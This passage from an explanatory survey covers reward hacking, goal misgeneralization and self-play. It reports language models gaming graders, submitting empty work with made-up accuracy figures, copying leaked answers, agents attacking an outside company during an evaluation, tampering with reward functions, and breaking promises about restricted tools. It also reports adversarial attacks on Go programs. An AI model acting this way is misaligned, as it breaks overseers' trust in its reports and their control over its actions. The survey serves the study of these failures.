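Developers have since moved much of their training from learned reward models to automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. These checks are harder to fool with a confident tone or a long answer. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that a check on the final result rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound solution. In programming tasks, the model may also be able to find the answer or change the test.

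*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often this happens when an honest solution is available. In the benchmark, a model uses a computer with tools to do multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or training a classifier. A separate program outside the model's reach checks the results, and logs of the run show whether the model took a shortcut. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to filter a large log but copied the answers from a file that the grader had left in the workspace. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier but found that the checking script never loaded it, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

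Thaman tested 13 models released up to late 2025 and found rates of such exploits ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on supervised examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Sonnet 4.5's result shows that a capable model can have a low rate. Each model faced only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

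Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Difficulty also mattered in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which gave recent coding models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 problems from three large software projects. Gui had removed all traces of the later fixes and cut off the network, so the models could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt had stalled.

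Gui suspects that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but he didn't test that explanation. His classification is also open to question because it puts searches outside the project's own files, including queries about installed software, in the most serious category. A programmer might run the same queries for innocent reasons, such as fixing a problem with a software package's dependencies, which was one of the 20 tasks.

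A model could learn to cheat from hard problems if it finds loopholes more often than solutions. Suppose each answer has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 1% chance of exploiting a loophole. In a group of 16 answers, the chance of at least one honest solution is 0.16%, while the chance of at least one exploit is about 15%. Exploits therefore earn almost all the reward on that problem, and training reinforces them. On a problem that the model solves half the time, honest solutions would be far more common than exploits and would receive most of the reinforcement.

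In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents apparently did this mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

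### Does the habit spread?

Several controlled studies suggest that when a model learns to exploit a loophole in one training environment, the behaviour can spread to others. As Thaman summarizes them, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless reward hacks and found that the models went on to hack rewards in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used reinforcement learning in programming environments. Models that learned to hack their reward there also showed deception and sabotage in some evaluations, and certain countermeasures reduced the effect.

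*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows how such a study can separate hacking from progress. It trains four open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 1,461 programming tasks with GRPO. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward, while a strict one checks the same programs without affecting training. If 80% of programs passed the leaky evaluator and 50% passed the strict one, the 30-point difference would measure how much of the apparent success was false.

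This study follows MacDiarmid and colleagues in giving the models information about the testing environment beforehand, either in the prompt or in earlier training documents. Such experiments are good evidence about what happens after a model has learned to hack, but weaker evidence about how often a model would discover a hack unaided.

Wang and colleagues propose that models learn a general strategy, which is to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and look for whichever is easier to satisfy. This would explain why a habit learned on harmless examples appears in new settings. It is still a hypothesis, and the habit could also spread because the new settings resemble those examples.

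### Penalties and early stopping

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β towards a reference model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × e^(r/β), where π_ref(a) is the answer's probability under the reference model and r is its reward. If a hack starts with a probability of 0.001 and earns 1 while everything else earns 0, its final probability is about 13% at β = 0.2 and about 96% at β = 0.1. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a hack rare permanently, but it would hold back an honest solution with the same reward and initial probability just as much.

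In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty caused the true reward to level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Stopping early avoids the decline if designers know when to stop. They can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising after true reward peaks. They need a trusted measure of true reward, such as fresh human judgments or tests without loopholes, and they need to apply it often, because an abrupt change like the ones Pan and colleagues saw could fall between two checks. Stopping also leaves the faulty reward in place, so the decline can begin as soon as training resumes.

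### Restricting the direction of updates

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, instead limit the directions in which the weights can change. Their method, *trusted-direction projection*, has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and record how its weights change.
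2. Break this change down into separate directions and keep the K largest as the trusted ones.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along the trusted directions, giving more weight to those that changed most in the clean training.

For example, a gradient might have components of 2, 2 and 5 along three directions, of which only the first two are trusted. If the first direction accounts for three quarters of the trusted change and the second for one quarter, the update scales the first two components to 1.5 and 0.5 and discards the 5.

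Deng and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion weights, using mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole, and compared the method with plain reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization. The last two are techniques that make training smoother.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
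|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Plain reinforcement learning reproduced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found, with an automatic check instead of a learned reward model. Within about 50 updates, the agent was exploiting the loophole heavily despite a KL penalty. But the penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001, which makes e^(r/β) so large that the penalty would have almost no effect on the final policy.

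The projection clearly delayed hacking, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents hacking. Deng and colleagues report no hacking up to 200 updates with K = 5 or 10, and with K = 1 the model was still not hacking after 400. Their settings suggest that each update used 256 problems. If so, two passes through the data took about 190 updates, and the last column of the table ends just before the larger values of K stopped working.

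Plain reinforcement learning also reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so stopping it at its peak would have achieved most of what the projection did. With the projection, nobody has to find the right moment to stop. But the projection needs clean examples, and the new skill must lie roughly in the directions those examples reveal.

Deng and colleagues argue that hacking arises more fundamentally from updates that drift away from the model's natural path of learning than from a badly designed reward. They found that the main direction of change was less stable in a run with hacking than in one without it. But the drift increased the reward because of the loophole. They also didn't compare their projection with one onto equally few random directions, so part of the delay in hacking may come from restricting how much the model can learn. They describe the study as preliminary.

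### Better graders

A better grader changes the reward itself. If the grader ranked policies exactly as the designers would, there would be nothing to hack. An improved but imperfect reward model still moves the peak further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues also considered regularly replacing the reward model with one trained on the latest policy's answers. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add up, k rounds move the peak k times as far from the starting policy. In the earlier example, four rounds would move it from 2.7 to 10.9. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds, and even then it only postpones the decline. Replacing people with AI graders makes frequent updates cheaper, but these graders, including a model that grades itself, have their own blind spots.

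Closing a specific loophole can be more effective. When Thaman restricted what models could read and change, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed as many tasks as before. This is the strongest result among these remedies, but it comes from models that had already finished training and covers only exploits that Thaman's rules could detect. A check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged revealed no missed exploits, but new models may find other exploits.

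Closing a loophole before training prevents a model from earning reward through it, whereas closing it afterwards blocks the exploit without changing the policy. Removing the learned behavior would take retraining. In Gui's sealed environment, most of the models still searched for answers even though there were none to find.

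## When the reward is right but the agent learns another goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward measures exactly what the designers want. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, an agent with the wrong goal scores badly in new situations on the same reward it was trained with.

### Running past the coin

The agents mentioned earlier that ignored a misplaced coin were playing CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin gave the only reward, which was 10, and ended the episode. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

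For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. Agents that ran past it still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, so the researchers counted these runs separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck, which are failures of skill.

The coin did have some influence on the trained agents, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels improved the results greatly, and larger shares helped more. The 100,000 original levels had varied in almost every other way, but they lacked the one variation the agents needed, which was in the coin's position relative to the end of the level.

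PPO also trains a critic, which had learned something different from the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location, which fits what the critic valued better than what the actor did.

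### Corners, colours and keys

The same thing happened in other games. In one maze task, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent did better with larger regions, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

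In a second maze task, position gave no clue to the goal. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. This figure leaves out cases in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. It is less clear that the agent was wrong here, because nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the gem was a mistake only by the standard of what the designers intended.

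In the third task the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which needlessly delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

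### A goal or a bad habit?

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization builds on the test described earlier, which compares a goal-directed agent with an unoptimized "device". The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its paths τ through that environment must satisfy, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over all candidate reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The other side is the same average over all candidate devices.

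Langosco and colleagues scored both explanations in a simple grid world. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, and a device's only input was the type of square it was facing. A lower number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
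| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 7% |

The test correctly separated the second behaviour from the third. But the researchers generated these paths from simple rules, not trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on which goals and devices one allows. If the devices included a rule such as "take the shortest route to this square", the gap would shrink.

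Whether to say that a real agent "pursues another goal" or "learned a bad habit" therefore depends on which description predicts more of its behaviour. In the bare corridor, a robot that aims for the right-hand end and one that only steps right behave identically, so assuming a goal doesn't improve the prediction. CoinRun is a borderline case. A memorized sequence of moves would fail because every level is new, but a few reflexes such as "run right and jump at gaps" might succeed. The permeable wall also supports the reflex explanation, because an agent that wanted to reach the end of the level had no reason to keep running once it got there.

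The maze with the cheese is stronger evidence that the agent has learned a goal. The route to the upper right corner often leads down or left at first, so a preference for one direction wouldn't get the mouse there. We can predict its route through an unfamiliar maze by assuming that it is heading for the corner, while explaining its behavior by habit would require a different habit for each maze.

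### Why the gradient cannot choose

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations. There must also be a *proxy*, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

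If two goals always earn the same reward during training, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns, because the policy gradient depends on the reward function only through the rewards the agent receives. Suppose one team rewards its robot for entering the dock, another rewards its robot for reaching the right-hand end, and the dock is always at that end. If both robots start with the same weights and the same random numbers, every return and every update will be identical, so the teams will end up with the same network. Longer training or a better gradient estimate wouldn't change this.

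What the network learns then depends on how it processes its input. Suppose it computes its preference for "right" over "left" as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. The feature x₁ is a faint signal of where the dock is, +0.2 when the dock is on the right and −0.2 when it is on the left. The feature x₂ is always 1, so w₂ acts as a fixed bias toward "right". Each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so w₂ grows five times as fast as w₁, and w₂x₂ contributes 25 times as much to the preference as w₁x₁.

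When the total preference reaches 5, the robot goes right 99.3% of the time. About 4.81 of that comes from the fixed leaning and only 0.19 from the dock. If the dock moves to the left, the preference falls to 4.62, and the robot still goes right 99% of the time. By then the gradient has almost vanished, because the robot already earns nearly all the reward available in its training corridors.

A deep network is far more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues expect proxies that are easier to learn to have a similar advantage there. A proxy may depend on simpler features, as moving right is simpler than recognizing a coin, or it may bring success more often, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

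So far this idea explains results better than it predicts them. The experiments show that agents followed colour rather than shape, but they don't separately measure how simple each feature was for the network. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Until that is known, designers can't rely on the network to learn the right goal, so they have to make the intended goal and the proxy earn different rewards in training.

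### Looking for the levels that matter

The 2% result suggests that a few such levels may be enough, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few are sometimes not enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly may lose more than some amount C of the true return. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

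Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, training finds a policy within ε of the best average return, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, where α is no larger than ε. That policy can then be one that pursues the proxy perfectly. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels after training, it may fall short of the best average return by more than βC. With α and ε both at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 afterwards. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it makes no assumption about which policy the network tends to learn.

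The alternative uses *regret*, the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret in any level is as small as possible. The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of this optimum also gets within ε of the best true return under any mix of the levels, for a reason that takes three steps:

1. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
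2. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every single level.
3. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so regret is at most ε even if every level after training is distinguishing.

If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound loosens by that amount.

An adversary, another part of the training program, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Suppose the dock is on the right in 990 corridors and on the left in 10. A robot that always goes right has regret only in those 10. Random sampling would choose them 1% of the time, while an ideal adversary would choose only them until the robot learned to follow the dock. Designers don't need to know the proxy in advance. Choosing levels by regret also works better than choosing those with the lowest returns, because an unsolvable level always has a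 low return but no regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with PPO in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. When levels were sampled at random, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalize correctly in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

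The experiments compared random sampling with two kinds of adversary. One, called PLR, stores levels with high regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels. Agents trained with any version of either adversary learned to find the cheese away from the corner when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. With the strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret, agents did well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

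Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level, which the researchers found by solving the mazes with a separate algorithm. Most real tasks have no such solver, so the more practical versions used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, its estimated regret for opening one is zero, but its true regret is the reward for the other two. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on the key task. Its greater freedom to choose levels seems to have let the estimation errors distort its choices more.

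The adversary also has to find distinguishing levels before it can favour them. When the original mix contained none, PLR had none to replay, and ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked. Within these limits, this approach is the most principled remedy so far for this kind of failure, but the evidence comes from small mazes.

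### Is reward itself the goal?

The reward signal itself is one possible goal that fits every training level, including the distinguishing ones. A robot that cared only about the signal would enter the dock in every corridor and have no regret. It would behave differently only if it found a way to get the signal without docking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats such tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

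Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents are unlikely to end up with reward itself as their goal. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations need not involve any thought of reward.

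Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen the network's responses to trash and bins, because those are what it has been processing. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will never have acted to get the button pressed. A robot that aims to tidy up might even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting updates would weaken that goal.

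Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in a room. He also argues that theorems about reaching the best policy don't apply, because they require an agent to try everything, including seizing the reward button, and real agents don't explore that thoroughly.

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objects that a system that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent could come to value the task early, while task and reward still coincide, and later avoid experiences that would change that value. Lukas Finnveden doubts that this can last if task and reward always differ slightly.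 For example, when people score the answers, a model can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what will impress them.

The disagreement thus depends largely on how closely reward and task match during training, and on when the agent first notices a difference. If they match perfectly, the gradient does not favour pursuing reward over doing the task. If they often differ, pursuing reward earns more, and Christiano's argument becomes much stronger. *When is reward ever the optimization target* further argues that the claim fails even for policy gradients because of *meta-learning*, in which training produces a network that can itself learn. An agent that faces a new task in every episode and can observe its rewards may well learn to track them, since that is how it finds out what to do.

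Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, seem to take the opposite view. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward in a rich environment. Even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles could need vision, navigation, an understanding of tides and the ability to persuade people to help. They predict that powerful learning agents in such environments will develop these abilities, and that many different rewards would produce similar ones.

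This claim is about abilities, and Silver and colleagues explicitly leave open what the agent is like inside. Turner's claim is about what the trained agent would choose if getting the reward and doing the task required different actions. Both claims can be true of the same agent. In CoinRun, reward was enough to teach jumping and dodging, and a reward for reaching the wall would have taught the same skills. If many rewards lead to similar abilities, we can infer little about an agent's goal from its abilities.

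The two positions differ on what happens after the coin moves. Silver and colleagues treat generalization as continued learning in one long stream of experience. On this view, running right is a temporary error that the lost reward would correct if the agent kept learning. Turner expects that a sufficiently capable agent might avoid experiences that would change its goal. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast agents learn, and their argument applies to agents that succeed in maximizing reward. It therefore gives little assurance that a policy will recover if its weights are frozen or it no longer tries the actions that would correct it.

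### Tests on language models

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he explains that he had expected agents to learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still thinks models are unlikely to begin pursuing the reward signal directly and spontaneously. He points to an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude modified its own reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials, but accepts that the experiment doesn't test whether a model cares about reward without tampering with it.

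Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If the first copy then uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 40 points measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Reading a lot about comprehensions would affect both copies alike, so it shouldn't create a gap.

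They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, and the unmodified model's was 33.

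The effect extended beyond programming style. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. In another example, a late version was asked for a random odd number but also given stray data showing that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

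This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks will be rewarded. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training a released model would receive.

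In a related problem, a capable agent whose goal comes from a prompt instead of a reward can also end up pursuing the wrong goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes simulated stock traders whose assigned goal, such as reducing their portfolio's emissions, competes with another, such as profit. When switching goals caused agents to drift, those that named a changed goal almost always described a mixture of the two goals.

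More detailed grading may not catch either problem. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that models that score each step of an answer have been shown to work mainly in mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. An agent that runs past the coin clears each obstacle correctly, so a grader that checked one jump at a time would find nothing wrong.

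## Agents that judge and correct themselves

An agent that grades itself, like any other grader, can correct only the errors it detects. Agents can help correct themselves in several ways. A program can learn a game by playing against itself, a language model can turn its own votes or judgments into rewards, and an agent can change its behaviour during an attempt while its weights stay the same. In each case nobody tells the agent which of its decisions were wrong, so it has to get that information from another source. None of these methods involves an AI system designing its successor, which would mean choosing a new system's architecture, data and training method.

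### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its training repeats a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
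2. A search simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried so far.
3. The share of simulations that went through each move gives new probabilities, π(a), which the program uses to choose its move. It plays both sides in this way.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights.

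Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds a strong reply to A, so 20 of its 100 simulations go through A, 70 through B and 10 through C. The slope for each move's preference is π(a) − p(a), or −0.4 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, so the next search from this position starts with a better guess. If the network had predicted v = 0.5 and the program lost, the first term of the formula would move v down towards −1.

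The search improves on the network because it examines what happens after each move, but it uses the same network to evaluate most of the positions it reaches. The independent information comes from the rules, which correctly score the finished positions that the search reaches near the end of a game, whatever the network predicted. Learning from these results makes the network's values more useful for searches that start earlier in the game. The reward for docking spread backwards through the corridor in much the same way.

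AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 specialized chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The rules score every finished game correctly, but this can't correct an agent's misjudgment of positions that never come up in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and trains in a similar way to AlphaZero.

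Researchers trained an *adversary* to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing early so that the game ended while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training.

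The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its confidence often drops only one move before the capture.

More search only partly protected KataGo from the adversary. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on a fast home computer. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being the better Go player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

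This result was surprising because both players in self-play constantly look for ways to win. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo has a limited network, plays a limited number of games and meets an opponent with the same blind spots. One side has to spend many moves surrounding a circular group to capture it. If its network rates the group as safe, its search is unlikely to pursue those moves. The group then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the rating. The adversary started from a random network that didn't share this misjudgment, and its training rewarded any way of beating KataGo.

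### Defences that failed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended network at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

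| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used variations on the circular attack. Human players see little difference between the variations and can defend against them all in the same way, but the networks had learned to handle particular versions instead of the attack in general. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096.

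The vision transformer's failure rules out convolutional networks as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. However, they trained no comparable program without self-play, and they acknowledge that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally. They suggest training against more, and more varied, opponents. This would take a lot of computation, since finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

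### When the majority is wrong

The rules of Go determine who won, but a language model may have to answer a question for which nobody has supplied the correct answer. One substitute for a supplied answer is a majority vote, in which the model answers the question many times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one.

Suppose the correct answer is 15. The model outputs 15 in 30% of its attempts, 12 in 50%, and something else in 20%. In a typical group of ten answers, 12 wins with five votes. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

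He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how far this can go. If each round fully maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β towards the latest policy, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1:

| Round | Answers "12" (average reward) | Answers "15" (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
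| 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. Voting therefore amplifies the answer the model already tends to give, whether right or wrong, so if 15 had started with 50% of the answers, the same process would have raised accuracy to 95%.

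### Large gains without an answer key

Voting can still work well if the majority is right often enough. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. The model wrote 64 answers to each question to determine the majority, and GRPO trained it on 32 of them. A mathematics model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. But its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

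Training raised performance above that of the original majority vote. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote score before training. As the model improved, so did its votes, which provided better rewards for the next round.

It is less clear why training helped on AIME, where the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 because it differs from a majority answer that is also wrong.

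An update can favour a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are right, so that figure is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that of ten answers, two agree on the same wrong number, one is correct, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The seven receive the right reward, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But the two wrong answers that agree each have an advantage of +2, while the correct answer has −0.5, like the other seven.

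Some of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, an untrained model with 1.5 billion weights scored 25.9% on the easiest questions and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut this average to 624. The model may have improved partly by learning to finish its answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) also cites evidence that gains from such training can come from meaningless rewards or from test questions in a model's earlier training data, and says it is unsettled when training without labels works.

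### Collapse into agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that prolonged training with majority votes can lead a model to give the same answer to everything, since that is the easiest way to make its answers agree. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on three sets of mathematics questions and tested it on others. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as the original on average. On two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched that achieved by training with the correct answers.

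On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model was producing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because a constant answer always wins the vote that determines the reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

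- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers, about 1% of the data.
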